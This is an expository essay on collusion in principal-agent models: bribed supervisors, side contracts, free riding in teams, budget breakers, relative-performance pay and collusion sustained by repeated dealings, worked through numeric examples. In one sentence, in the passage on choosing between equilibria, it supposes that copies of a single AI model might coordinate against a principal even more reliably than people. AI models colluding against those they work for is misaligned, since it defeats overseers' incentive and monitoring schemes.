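# Collusion among agents and the assumptions behind collusion-proof mechanisms

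## The principal, the agents and what counts as collusion

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on the actions or knowledge of another, the agent, who has its own aims and whom the principal cannot fully observe. Shareholders have this problem with managers, patients with doctors, and governments with the firms they regulate. The principal sets the rules and the pay and bears the result, and economists who study incentives work out which ones serve the principal best. When there are two or more agents, they may collude by secretly coordinating against the principal, and a pay scheme that works well on each agent separately may then fail.

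When a train company runs a line without ticket gates, the company is the principal. A passenger without a ticket is the agent, because the company's income depends on what he does and on things that only he knows. The company employs an inspector to walk through the carriages, collect fares and report what she sees. Economists call her a supervisor, meaning a party the principal hires to observe an agent and report back. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* lists the inspector who takes a bribe from a passenger without a ticket among the ordinary cases of collusion, along with auditors who side with employees and regulators who side with the industry.

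### Hidden action and hidden information

The inspector has aims of her own too. The company cannot see whether she walks the train or sits in the staff compartment, so it must base her pay on something correlated with her action, here the takings. This problem of hidden action is called moral hazard. Suppose that the effort of walking costs her the equivalent of 12 euros a shift, and that takings are high on eight shifts in ten if she walks and on two in ten if she sits. A bonus of *b* euros for high takings is then worth 0.8*b* − 12 to her if she walks and 0.2*b* if she sits, so she walks only if *b* is at least 20. This is an incentive constraint, which requires that the agent do at least as well by taking the action the principal wants as by taking any other. The contract must also meet a participation constraint, which requires that the job be worth at least as much to her as her best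 alternative. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) writes the principal's problem in this form, as the search for the most profitable contract that meets both constraints.

If her best alternative is worth nothing, a bonus of 20 leaves her 4 euros a shift better off than she needs to be to take the job. The company could recover the 4 euros by paying her 16 after a good shift and charging her 4 after a bad one, since the difference is still 20. This assumes that she does not mind risk; if she does, the company must pay her extra for bearing it. Limited liability rules out that contract because it limits how much the company can make her pay or lose. In Cont's model, her wage cannot fall below zero.

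The difficulty with the passenger is hidden information. Suppose the fare is 30 euros from the first station on the line and 10 from the last stop before the city, and the company does not know where he boarded. This private information about himself is his type. If the company simply asks, a passenger from the first station will name the last stop and pay 10 euros instead of 30. The 20 euros he saves are his information rent, the gain he makes from knowing something the company does not. The company could shrink this rent by making the cheaper fare less attractive, for instance by putting everyone who claims it in a carriage without seats, but honest short-distance passengers would then have to stand needlessly. Cont describes the same trade-off inside a firm, where the principal asks too little effort of the less productive agent so that the more productive one has less to gain by posing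 as him.

The company can do better if it has an inspector who saw the man board at the first station. If she reports it, the company charges him 30, which eliminates his rent.

### Checking one deviation at a time

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) provides the usual way to predict whether the inspector will report what she saw. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the company pays the inspector the same wage whatever she reports, charges the fare that matches her report, and takes the passenger at his word if she reports seeing nothing. She gains nothing by lying, and neither does he, because he expects her to tell the truth. Every incentive constraint therefore holds, and honesty is a Nash equilibrium. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) shows that a flat wage is all the principal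 needs, provided that it can observe every payment between the other two.

If the passenger gives her 5 euros to report that she saw nothing, he pays the company 10 euros instead of 30. He gains 15 euros, she gains 5 and the company loses 20. Checking the individual constraints cannot reveal this deal, because neither person gains by acting alone. She earns nothing by staying silent without a bribe, and he loses money if he bribes her and she reports him anyway. Nash's theory excludes such deals by design. He wrote that it rests on "the absence of coalitions", with each participant acting independently and without communication, and he classed games in which players form coalitions enforced by an umpire separately, as cooperative games.

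The deal between inspector and passenger is a side contract, an agreement hidden from the principal about what to do or report and who pays whom. The stake is what the agent gains if the supervisor falsifies or withholds her report, here 20 euros, which is the most he would pay as a bribe. The transfer cost is the share of the bribe's value lost in the transfer. If he owns a restaurant and can offer her only free dinners, which she values at half of what they cost him, the transfer cost is one half. Cont writes *k*, a number between 0 and 1, for the share she receives, so a bribe of *b* is worth *kb* to her. An arrangement is collusion-proof if no feasible side contract makes the colluders better off than they would be playing as the principal intended.

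These terms let us measure the gap between individual and group incentives. The passenger's 20 euros buy dinners worth at most 10 euros to the inspector. A reward of at least 10 euros for reporting that he boarded at the first station therefore means the pair gains nothing from her silence, as long as she cannot invent a sighting. The group constraint requires a reward of *k* times the stake, whereas the individual constraints required none. This comparison is also central to Tirole's model of a supervisor who can hide evidence but not forge it.

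Agents who do the same kind of work can create a similar gap without a supervisor. Suppose a landlord pays a bonus to any sharecropper who delivers 100 sacks of grain. Two neighbours with 60 and 40 sacks would each miss the bonus, but they can deliver all the grain under one name and split it. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, remarks that where many agents can trade output among themselves, only pay that rises in a straight line with output survives, because they will use such trades to exploit any step or bend in the pay schedule.

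### Three ways to coordinate

So far the inspector has kept her side of the bargain. But if the company pays her a reward of 1 euro per report, she does better by taking the bribe and reporting the passenger anyway, and he is unlikely to be able to enforce the deal in court.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, studied players in this position, who can talk as much as they like but cannot bind themselves. Any agreement between them must be self-enforcing. It must be a Nash equilibrium, but that is not enough, because a group of players may still find a joint deviation that suits all its members and that they would carry out. Robert Aumann had earlier proposed a stricter test, strong Nash equilibrium, under which no coalition may have any improving deviation. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider that too strong because it also counts deviations that are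 not themselves self-enforcing. The bribe against a 1-euro reward is such a deviation, so honest reporting at that reward passes the test of Bernheim and colleagues but fails Aumann's. Honest reporting is also not collusion-proof at that reward if something can make the inspector keep her word. How much the company must pay therefore depends on what, if anything, enforces the colluders' agreement.

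Most proofs in this literature assume that something enforces side contracts, but don't say what. Cont explains in a footnote that assuming enforceable side contracts gives an upper bound on what the colluders can get and a lower bound on what the principal can. The assumption is sensible as a worst case, but it needs some defence as a description, because no court will enforce a bribe. Tirole points to a sense of honour, social custom and the fear of hurting someone one faces directly as reasons people keep such agreements. He also argues that colluders rarely pay each other in money, since money leaves evidence. For example, a foreman who covers for his workers gets a calm shop floor in return. A defence contractor gives a job to a civil servant it has dealt with, and if the government notices, the contractor can say it hired him for his talent.

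The prospect of meeting again can also hold colluders together. Suppose a passenger commutes and, on each trip, gives the inspector a favour worth *v* to her before she decides whether to report him for a reward of *r*. If she ever reports him, he stops the favours permanently and she reports him on every later trip. Let *δ* be the chance, after any trip, that the two will meet again. Silence is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*) to her in total. Betrayal is worth today's favour plus a reward on this trip and every later one, *v* + *r*/(1 − *δ*). She stays silent as long as *r* is no more than *δv*. If the favours are dinners worth 10 euros and the chance of meeting again is 90 per cent, the company needs a reward above 9 euros to break the arrangement, nearly as much as against an enforced contract. If it moves inspectors between lines so often that the chance falls to 20 per cent, a reward above 2 euros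 is enough.

The remedy is therefore to keep relationships short, and Tirole gives as examples organisations that make supervisors change posts, firms that bring in outside consultants, and journals that keep referees anonymous. He rightly calls this evidence casual, since each practice has other explanations. Consultants are also expensive and often see less than a permanent supervisor would. Martimort and Verdier (2003) apply the same logic to the whole economy. In their model, faster growth shortens the time horizon of colluding members of a firm, which makes their collusion harder to sustain. In a later passage that Glover (2012) quotes in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, Tirole says that where repetition enforces collusion, economists should model the repetition directly and not assume an enforceable contract.

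Agents can also coordinate with no agreement whatever. Glover works through a case with two managers, each in charge of a division. Effort costs a manager 1, and a manager receives a bonus of 10 only if her own division succeeds and the other fails. Given the probabilities of success in his example, the managers' expected gains, bonus minus effort, are these, with A's gain first:

| | B works | B shirks |
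|---|---|---|
| A works | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| A shirks | 0, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

If B works, A gets 0 either way and has no reason to shirk. If B shirks, A gets 1 by shirking and only 0.5 by working. Both working and both shirking are therefore Nash equilibria, and both managers prefer the one in which they shirk. The company pays each of them an expected bonus of 1 in either equilibrium, but when they shirk, each division succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.7. Holmström had this sort of scheme in mind when he warned that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. The company must double the bonus to 20 to make working at least as good as shirking whatever the other manager does, which also doubles the expected cost of getting both to work.

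The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the managers will play. One of Nash's own examples has three equilibria, one of which requires the players to randomise, and he added only that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of the other two. Two people with the same training may well choose the same equilibrium because each asks what someone like herself would do, and copies of a single AI model might do so even more reliably.

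Shared aims can have the same effect as shared reasoning. An inspector who thinks that fares are too high may let the passenger off without getting anything in return. The company meant its reward of 10 euros to be worth more to her than his dinners, but the reward will stop her from letting him off only if acting on her conviction is worth less than 10 euros to her.

A proof that allows for every enforceable side contract covers Glover's two managers, who could have agreed on the same plan without any payment. It covers the sympathetic inspector only if the principal has counted that sympathy as part of what the inspector gains. Proofs that rely on colluders having trouble paying or trusting one another cover fewer cases, because people who already want the same outcome don't need bribes or promises.

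### When coordination helps the principal

Side contracts between agents can benefit the principal. Two inspectors on the same train may agree that each will walk through her half of the train as long as the other does, and each can tell far better than the company whether the other is doing so. Itoh (1990), in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing*, identifies conditions under which the principal prefers its agents to form a coalition. If the agents can observe each other's effort perfectly, side contracts about effort can lower the cost of getting them to work. Otherwise, they can only insure each other against bad luck, which never makes the principal better off.

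Repeated dealings among agents can also either help or harm the principal. Glover describes schemes that pay colleagues on their joint result, giving each a reason to watch the others and punish slacking. Ishihara and Muramoto (2019), in *Cooperation or Collusion?*, find that paying agents more than is needed to keep them strengthens the sanctions they can use on one another, and that agents may use those sanctions to keep each other working or to sustain collusion that produces nothing.

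## Teams in which only the joint output can be seen

Glover's two managers ran separate divisions, so the company could compare their results. Often a company can see only one joint result. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont announced a plan that tied pay in its fibres division to the division's profit. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of research on team pay, works out what such a plan offers one employee. If a marketing specialist saves 10,000 dollars on advertising and half of that goes into a bonus pool for the division's 20,000 staff, her share is 25 cents, even though she did all the work of finding the saving. This is the free-rider problem, which arises when people share a joint result and nobody can tell their individual efforts apart.

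### Why sharing the output fails

Anna and Ben are partners. If Anna exerts effort *a*₁ and Ben exerts *a*₂, their output is worth *a*₁ + *a*₂, in thousands of euros. Effort *a* costs the person exerting it *a*²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the one before. Neither can see how hard the other works.

The surplus is the output minus the cost of both efforts. It is highest when each partner exerts 1, because beyond that point a little more effort costs more than it adds. Output is then 2, each partner's effort costs 1/2, and the surplus is 1. But if they split the output equally, Anna and Ben each receive only half of what their own effort adds, so each exerts only 1/2. Output falls to 1, each effort costs 1/8, and the surplus is 3/4. The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten such partners with equal shares would each exert 1/10 and produce a surplus of 0.95, compared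 with a possible 5.

No other way of dividing the output would get Anna and Ben to exert an effort of 1 each. Holmström (1982) proved this for teams in general in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Suppose *n* ≥ 2 agents produce an output *x*. Agent *i* receives a share *sᵢ*(*x*) and bears a cost *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*) for effort *aᵢ*. A sharing rule balances the budget if the shares add up to *x* for every *x*. Holmström showed that no budget-balancing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium.

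The proof assumes that output depends only on the agents' efforts, not on luck. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, never at an increasing rate, and the cost of effort rises smoothly, never at a decreasing rate. Efficiency requires some effort from everyone. Pay depends only on output, and agents value each extra dollar equally, so they are indifferent to risk. An agent's share may be negative, so the theorem sets no limit on fines.

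The short proof compares two conditions. At the efficient point, a little more effort by agent *i* adds exactly as much to output as it costs:

∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*)

An agent who thinks only of her own pay stops at that point only if

*sᵢ*′(*x*) · ∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*)

Both can hold only if *sᵢ*′(*x*) = 1, meaning that agent *i* receives all of each extra euro. Every one of the *n* agents would have to receive the full euro at once, but their shares of it add up to one euro.

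Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. A rule with a sudden drop in pay might do better. His lecture notes give an argument that covers every rule. Suppose Anna and Ben's output falls from 2 to 1.9. Nobody can tell which of them exerted 0.9 instead of 1, but whoever did saved effort worth 0.095. The rule must therefore cut Anna's share by at least 0.095 to deter her, and Ben's by at least as much to deter him. Together they must lose at least 0.19, but there is only 0.1 less to share. In a team of *n*, deterring everyone from a small shortfall means cutting total pay by almost *n* times the shortfall.

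Some partnerships escape the theorem because they don't fit its assumptions. Legros and Matthews, in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, identify one such type, a team whose members' efforts are useless without each other. Suppose two people split their output equally, and that output is twice the smaller of their two efforts, as it might be when they carry furniture together. If one of them, Anna, eases off slightly, output falls by twice as much, and her half of that loss equals the full value of the effort she withheld. It is then an equilibrium for each to exert an effort of 1.

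### Paying for a target

Anna and Ben can also achieve efficient effort if they don't always share out the whole output. Suppose each receives 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If Ben exerts 1, Anna must exert 1 to reach the target, which leaves her with 1/2 after the cost of her effort. She would receive nothing if she exerted less, and no extra pay if she exerted more. The same is true for Ben, so efficient effort is now an equilibrium. The threat works because the pair loses 2 in pay even if output falls only slightly short.

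Zero effort by both is also an equilibrium, because if Ben does nothing, Anna would have to exert 2 to reach the target alone, at a cost of 2 for a payment of 1. Other equilibria are lopsided. If Anna expects Ben to exert 0.6, her best response is to exert the remaining 1.4, which leaves her with 0.02 and him with 0.82.

Unlike Glover's managers, who both preferred the equilibrium in which they shirked, Anna and Ben are each better off working, so talking to each other helps the scheme if they trust each other's word. *Productivity under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997) compared several group schemes in the laboratory and found that those based on relative performance did better than those based on targets. A group's performance also depended on its history under the previous scheme, as it would if people's expectations of each other determined which equilibrium they play.

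If output is 1.9, the contract gives neither partner any of it, but both would rather share it than throw it away. If they expect to share it, the threat of losing it doesn't deter them. Holmström's solution is to promise the output to an outsider whenever the team misses the target. The outsider has no reason to renegotiate, because that would mean giving up 1.9. Economists call such a person a budget breaker, since the agents' pay no longer has to add up to their output. Selling the project to Anna and Ben would not solve the problem, because as joint owners they would again divide the whole output between them.

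Holmström saw this as a new role for the principal, and a reason firms that partly separate ownership from labour might do better than partnerships. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had earlier explained owners as people who watch the workers and keep the profit as their reward for watching well, whereas Holmström's outsider doesn't need to watch anyone.

### What the outsider gains from failure

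The outsider receives nothing if the team reaches 2 and almost 2 if it just misses. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that this creates a moral hazard for the outsider, who can secretly offer to pay Ben 1.01 if output is at least 1.99 but below 2. Ben exerts effort of 0.99, receives slightly more than his bonus and saves a little effort. The outsider collects 1.99 and has 0.98 left after paying Ben. Anna, who worked as hard as she was supposed to, gets nothing. The lower limit of 1.99 stops Ben from taking the bribe and doing no work.

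The deal hardly reduces output, and almost all of the colluders' gain comes from the bonus Anna loses. Once she foresees the deal, she has no reason to work either, so efficient effort is no longer an equilibrium.

Transfer costs protect her only if they are large. Ben wants a bribe worth at least 1 to him, which costs the outsider 1/*k* if Ben receives a share *k* of its value. Since the outsider would keep almost 2 before paying the bribe, the deal is profitable unless *k* is about one half or less. In a team of ten who each receive 1 for an output of 10, the outsider would keep almost 10 and still need to bribe only one person, so *k* would have to be about one tenth or less to prevent the deal. Larger teams are therefore easier to sabotage. Adding a second outsider to discipline the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second could also profit from a secret deal.

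Eswaran and Kotwal offer this as a reason firms spend so much on supervision even though a group penalty would save the expense. In Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment, supervision got people to work hard, but only if the chance of a check was high, which made supervision costly.

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied with a way of paying the outsider that removes the incentive to cheat. 鵜野 sets out three versions of the reply. In the first, the workers can see the output and only effort affects it, so a shortfall proves that someone cheated, and they can dismiss the outsider and give the money to charity. In the second, rivals compete for the outsider's job, so anyone who profits from it is replaced by someone who charges less. In the third, the outsider receives a fixed fee, whatever the output.

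鵜野 also reviews the objections. Workers who can dismiss the outsider can probably also insist on getting the forfeited output back, which makes the penalty ineffective again. The threat of dismissal means little to an outsider about to retire. Workers who foresee this will dismiss the outsider a year earlier, but that year becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every year before it. A fixed fee removes the outsider's interest in failure, but somebody still has to receive the 1.99. If it goes to a charity, the charity has a reason to bribe Ben.

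Workers may not be able to see even the joint output. At Du Pont, a union representative asked how employees would know whether they had reached the profit target, and some feared that management would use write-downs to wipe out the profit. A manager who controls the accounts can make a team appear to miss its target without bribing any of its members.

In *Optimal Team Contracts*, Andolfatto and Nosal (1997) argue that Eswaran and Kotwal's criticism fails if secret deals must satisfy the same incentive constraints as the main contract. Ben's part of the bargain does satisfy them, because an effort of 0.99 is his best choice once he can count on the bribe. But after receiving the 1.99, the outsider would rather keep it all than pay him. If the outsider pays in advance, Ben would rather keep the 1.01, exert 1 and collect his bonus too. The deal therefore needs something to enforce it, like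 most side contracts in this literature.

Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Contracting with Third Parties*, assume that colluders can enforce a side contract that depends on output, since anyone can see output. They prove that if the original contract also depends only on output, adding an outsider achieves nothing that the team couldn't achieve alone. In a team of Anna and Ben, the outsider and Ben act as a single partner who receives everything Anna doesn't. Anna and this combined partner therefore share the whole output, so Holmström's theorem applies to them.

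Their remedy is to let the outsider inform on one of the agents if output differs from the efficient level. The agent whom the outsider names pays a fine, half of which goes to the other agent and half to the outsider. With a fine of 2, the payments are as follows:

| | Anna | Ben | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 1.99, outsider silent | 0 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Output 1.99, outsider names Ben | 1 | −2 | 2.99 |

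Suppose the outsider has again promised Ben 1.01. After paying the bribe, the outsider has 0.98 if he stays silent and 1.98 if he names Ben. Whoever enforces the side contract can see the output but not the report, so the bribe can't depend on the outsider's silence. Ben therefore expects to pay the fine. To gain from the deal, he would need a bribe slightly above 2.99, which is more than the outsider would have, so he refuses.

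However, the outsider would receive the same 2.99 for naming Anna. Ben would then get 1, and the two colluders would have 3.99 between them at her expense. In their proof, Baliga and Sjöström select an equilibrium in which the outsider would name the partner in the deal, so nobody makes a deal. They argue that a designer can eliminate bad equilibria by adding a message that someone in Anna's position would want to send only if she knew the others were conspiring against her. Ben must also be able to pay a fine as large as the team's normal output. They acknowledge that limited liability would make their result harder to achieve.

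### Punishing at random

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, removes the need for the outsider by assuming that agents dislike risk. Suppose that losing a euro hurts Anna and Ben twice as much as gaining one pleases them. If the output reaches 2, they share it equally. If it falls short, they toss a coin, and the winner takes all the output plus 0.3 from the loser. All the money stays in the team, so the contract balances the budget.

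If Anna shirks, her best choice is an effort of 1/2, which reduces output to 1.5. She then has an even chance of receiving 1.8 or paying 0.3, and a loss of 0.3 matters as much to her as a gain of 0.6. On average the gamble is worth 0.6 to her, or 0.475 after the cost of her effort. Working properly leaves her with 0.5, so she works. If she weighed losses and gains equally, shirking would be worth 0.625 and the contract would fail. Rasmusen proves that an efficient contract of this kind exists if the agents are risk averse and either the possible fines or their risk aversion is large enough.

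In larger teams, the contract's designer can choose how many agents to punish. Suppose the output of ten agents falls just short of 10 and the fine is 1. Under what Rasmusen calls a scapegoat contract, one agent pays the fine and the other nine each get about 1.22. Under a massacre contract, nine agents pay and the remaining one gets about 19. The average payment is the same, but the massacre contract is riskier. Rasmusen shows that it deters shirking whenever any budget-balancing contract can, at least if output depends on effort alone.

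The agents will also want to renegotiate these contracts once they see a low output, because all of them would rather share it than face the draw. The draw must therefore be held immediately, after which the winners will block any change. If output takes time to appear, the team can hold the draw before it does, and anyone who objects must have shirked. Rasmusen suggests using published stock market results as the source of randomness, an idea also raised in an American price-fixing conspiracy among electrical firms as a way to allocate orders.

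Random punishment has the advantage that nobody outside the team profits from its failure. But Andolfatto and Nosal argue that Rasmusen's result relies on extreme conditions about whether others can verify what individuals do when they try to renegotiate. They find that efficient budget-balancing contracts are not feasible without those conditions. An enforceable side contract in which Anna and Ben insured each other against the coin toss would be just as damaging, because it would return them to equal shares and remove the risk that deters them.

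### Noise and limited wealth

Luck weakens a group penalty because a little shirking then makes failure only a little more likely. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen 2005), shows that this brings back free riding, as does uncertainty about where the target lies. Suppose luck changes Anna and Ben's output by anything from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. If both exert 1, output never falls below 1, so they always meet a target of 1. If Anna then cuts her effort by 0.1, the chance of missing the target is only 5 per cent. With a bonus of 1, she loses 0.05 on average and saves 0.095, so she shirks. To deter even slight shirking, the gap between her pay for success and for failure must be at least 2. For example, she could receive 1 for success and pay a fine of 1 for failure.

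Nobody pays that fine as long as both partners work, because output falls below 1 only if someone shirks. Holmström lists this in his Nobel lecture among the special cases in which a principal can get efficient effort at no extra cost. Usually, though, bad luck can make an honest team look lazy. Innocent people then sometimes pay the fine, and those who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. Rasmusen admits that the massacre contract might lose its advantage here, because it would punish so many people by accident. Luck also hides collusion. If Ben takes the outsider's bribe and output is 1.99, the shortfall looks like bad luck, and the workers in Gaynor's reply can no longer treat it as proof of cheating.

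The original target scheme needed no wealth from Anna or Ben because it only withheld their pay. Most of the repairs need fines, which work only on people who can pay them. Legros and Matthews show how much this ability to pay matters in a partnership that has no outsider and whose output does not depend on luck. In their method, one partner occasionally chooses an inefficient effort. Suppose Anna usually exerts 1 but now and then does nothing, and the contract makes up the difference in her effort costs so that she is equally willing to do either. Ben is supposed to exert 1 every time, so an output below 1 proves that he shirked, and he must pay Anna a fine.

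Ben's shirking can be detected only when Anna is idle, so the less often she is idle, the larger the fine must be. If she is idle one time in ten, the average surplus is 0.95 and a fine of a little over 2 is enough. If she is idle one time in a hundred, the surplus rises to 0.995, but the fine must be about 25, more than twelve times the output of a fully working team. Ben never has to pay the fine if he works, but it deters him from shirking only if he would be able to pay it.

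Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, give the exact condition under which a partnership can be efficient when output is partly random. If there is a limit on what each partner can lose, only the average limit matters for efficiency, so a wealthy partner can make up for a poor one. How the partners divide the liability also matters if each must find the partnership worth joining.

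Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only the joint output. Their analysis of American survey data is consistent with this.

A team can also do better by measuring more than one thing, such as the quality of its work as well as the quantity. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that with enough separate measures of output, in almost all cases some contract shares out the whole output, respects limited liability and gets everyone to work efficiently. There are enough measures if their number exceeds the total number of kinds of effort, counted separately for each agent, divided by one less than the number of agents. Anna and Ben, with one kind of effort each, would need three measures to meet this condition, while a team of three or more people with one kind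 each would need only two. The best contract in these cases also discourages collusion.

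## Co-workers who can observe each other and make side contracts

Holmström's theorem applies to partners whose output can be measured only as a total. A company that can measure each worker's output separately can pay each of them for it, but that output still depends on luck as well as effort. Much of that luck may be shared, as when a recession hits every salesperson, and comparing colleagues with each other cancels out the shared part.

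### Paying by comparison

Glover shows how much this can save. Two managers run separate divisions. In three years out of ten, the market is so good that both divisions succeed whatever the managers do. In the other years, a manager succeeds with probability 0.9 if she works and 0.8 if she shirks. Working costs her 1. If the company pays each manager a bonus for her own success, it must spend 13.29 per manager on average to get them to work, because it also pays the bonus in every good year, when effort makes no difference. If it pays a manager only when she succeeds and the other fails, the average cost is 9, the same as if there were no good years.

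Holmström derives this use of comparison from what he calls the informativeness principle. An additional measure improves an incentive contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's actions that the existing measures don't. If the same market affects both Anna and Ben, his sales figures help the company separate her effort from her luck.

But comparison also gives colleagues a reason to collude. Suppose Anna and Ben now work for a company that awards a prize of 10 to the one who works harder. High effort costs 3, low effort costs nothing, and equal efforts give them even odds. Their expected gains, with Anna's first, are:

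| | Ben works | Ben idles |
|---|---|---|
| Anna works | 2, 2 | 7, 0 |
| Anna idles | 0, 7 | 5, 5 |

Anna does better by working, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So if they compete, they both work and net 2 each. If they collude, they both idle and net 5 each. The company pays 10 in either case.

Idling together is not an equilibrium here, so Anna and Ben need a way to enforce their plan, unlike Glover's managers in the opening example. A side contract to split the prize equally, whoever wins it, would be enough. Each would then receive 5 whether they worked or not, so neither would work. They would not need to observe each other's effort.

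Comparing workers can also lead to sabotage, because Anna gains as much from spoiling Ben's work as from improving her own. The company can keep rivals apart. *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh, 1991) gives the example of sending two candidates for the same promotion to offices in California and Massachusetts. But people that far apart can't help each other or notice who is slacking.

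### Side contracts that save the company money

A company may gain more when colleagues who can see each other's effort cooperate than when they compete. *Regulating trade among agents* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1990) gives a condition under which this is true, and Itoh sets out the result in a simple model. Each agent's output is the sum of effort and luck. Each agent receives a fixed amount plus a share of each agent's output, and dislikes variance in pay. The agents see each other's effort perfectly and keep any agreement they make about it.

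Suppose the company wants Anna to work as hard as she would if she received a share *s* of her own output. If she and Ben act separately, she must receive that whole share herself. If they make side contracts, they choose the efforts that are best for the two of them together, so only their combined share of her output affects how hard she works. The company can therefore give each of them *s*/2 of both outputs. Ben then loses money if Anna slacks, and he can hold her to her promise to work because he sees what she does. If their luck is independent and they are equally averse to risk, splitting both outputs this way halves the variance of each person's pay, so the company doesn't have to compensate them for as much risk.

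However, this arrangement gives up the benefit of comparison, which requires Anna's pay to fall when Ben's output rises. Which method exposes the agents to less risk depends on the correlation *ρ* between their luck. For two identical agents with equally noisy outputs, the variance of each one's pay is proportional to 1 − *ρ*² under comparison and to (1 + *ρ*)/2 under shared pay with side contracts:

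| Correlation of luck | Comparison | Shared pay with side contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

The company should let these two agents collude if the correlation is below one half, and compare their performance if it is above. The threshold changes when the agents differ, but Holmström and Milgrom found that there is always some positive correlation below which side contracts help.

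The result depends on the agents seeing each other's effort, since mutual insurance alone never benefits the company. If the company sees only their total output, side contracts still help provided the agents are similar enough in their costs of effort and their dislike of risk. In his earlier paper on coalitions, Itoh also considers workers who can help each other and are under pressure to treat each other equally.

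In the special case where the agents are identical, work on separate tasks and have independent luck, the company gains nothing from measuring individual outputs once the agents make side contracts. It therefore doesn't need a supervisor to collect those measurements, which removes the risk of someone bribing the supervisor.

One objection is that the company could ask Anna and Ben to report each other's effort. If they know each other's effort and don't collude, a suitable reporting scheme can get them to work efficiently without exposing them to any risk. Side contracts would then make the company worse off. Itoh replies that effort is often hard to define in terms a court could enforce, although two colleagues may understand it well. He adds that agents who can make side contracts would also agree on what to report, so asking them would achieve nothing. The first reply is convincing for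 work that is hard to describe, but less convincing for routine tasks that a contract could specify.

### An architect and a builder

Itoh's agents can transfer money to each other freely, so they always choose whatever gives them the largest combined payoff. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies agents who can't. An architect gives a plan to a builder, who can tell from it how hard the architect worked. The architect can't see the builder's effort, and the company sees only whether the project succeeds. Neither agent has any wealth, so they can't pay fines and can pay each other only out of their wages.

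Suppose effort costs the architect and the builder 1 each. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.6 if only the architect does, 0.4 if only the builder does and 0.2 if neither does. The builder's effort raises the chance of success by 0.2, so he must receive 5 for a success to be willing to work. If somebody makes sure the architect works, he needs only 1.25 for a success, which covers the cost of his effort on average. The company could ask the builder to report on the plan and pay the architect only if the report is good. But an architect who has idled would bribe the builder to praise the plan, and the builder would lose nothing by accepting.

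The company does better if it pays the builder 6.25 for a success, pays the architect nothing, and lets the builder hire the architect. The builder offers the architect 1.25 for a good plan and keeps 5, so both work, and the average cost to the company is 5. If they worked in isolation and could not monitor each other, the cost would be 6. If the builder were rich enough to buy the project and bear its losses, the cost would be 2, which just covers their efforts. The company therefore gains from side contracts here, but loses much more from the agents' lack of wealth.

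It is sometimes better to put the architect in charge, even though he can't monitor the builder. Suppose the architect's effort costs 5 and the builder's still costs 1. The project now succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.3 if only the architect does, 0.4 if only the builder does and 0.2 if neither does. If it succeeds, the company pays 12 to whoever is in charge. After the cost of effort, the pair would earn 3.6 in total on average if both worked, and 3.8 if only the builder did. A builder in charge keeps this whole amount, so he doesn't pay the architect for a good plan.

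An architect in charge reasons differently. With a good plan, the builder's effort raises the chance of success by 0.5, so he will work for a payment of 2 on success. With a poor plan, his effort adds only 0.2, so he demands 5. The architect nets 3 if he works and 2.8 if he idles, so he works, even though the pair's total would be higher if he idled. The builder would be willing to pay the architect to idle, but he has no money unless the project succeeds, and if he promised away part of his 5, he would no longer have a reason to work.

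Baliga and Sjöström prove that a contract that pays only for success, with the right division of pay between the two agents, does as well as any scheme in which the agents also send public messages to the company. Sometimes the company must pay both agents directly. The proof assumes that side contracts are enforceable and that, when several are possible, the agents choose the one that suits the company best, which is a generous assumption.

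### Repeated dealings in place of a contract

If the company holds the same contest every month, the prospect of future prizes can hold Anna and Ben to their plan, as future dinners held the inspector to hers. Suppose they idle as long as neither has broken the agreement, and after any breach they both work in every later contest. Let *δ* be the weight Anna gives to next month's gains relative to this month's, which reflects both her patience and the chance that the contests will continue. Idling is worth 5/(1 − *δ*) to her in total. If she works while Ben idles, she gets 7 this month and 2 in every later month, or 7 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). She keeps the agreement if

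5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 7 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.4.

For a prize of *W*, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1 − 6/*W*. A larger prize makes the agreement harder to sustain because cheating is more tempting, but breaking the agreement this way is expensive. If two people don't collude, any prize above 6 is enough to make them work. If they do collude and *δ* is 0.9, the company needs a prize above 60.

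This calculation assumes that Ben finds out when Anna cheats. If he can't see her working, he knows only that she won, which would happen half the time even if she didn't cheat. Even five wins in a row would occur by chance one time in 32. The two could avoid this problem by splitting the prize each month, since Ben would notice if he didn't get his 5. But the winner would then be tempted to keep the whole 10, and would share it only if *δ* were at least 0.625.

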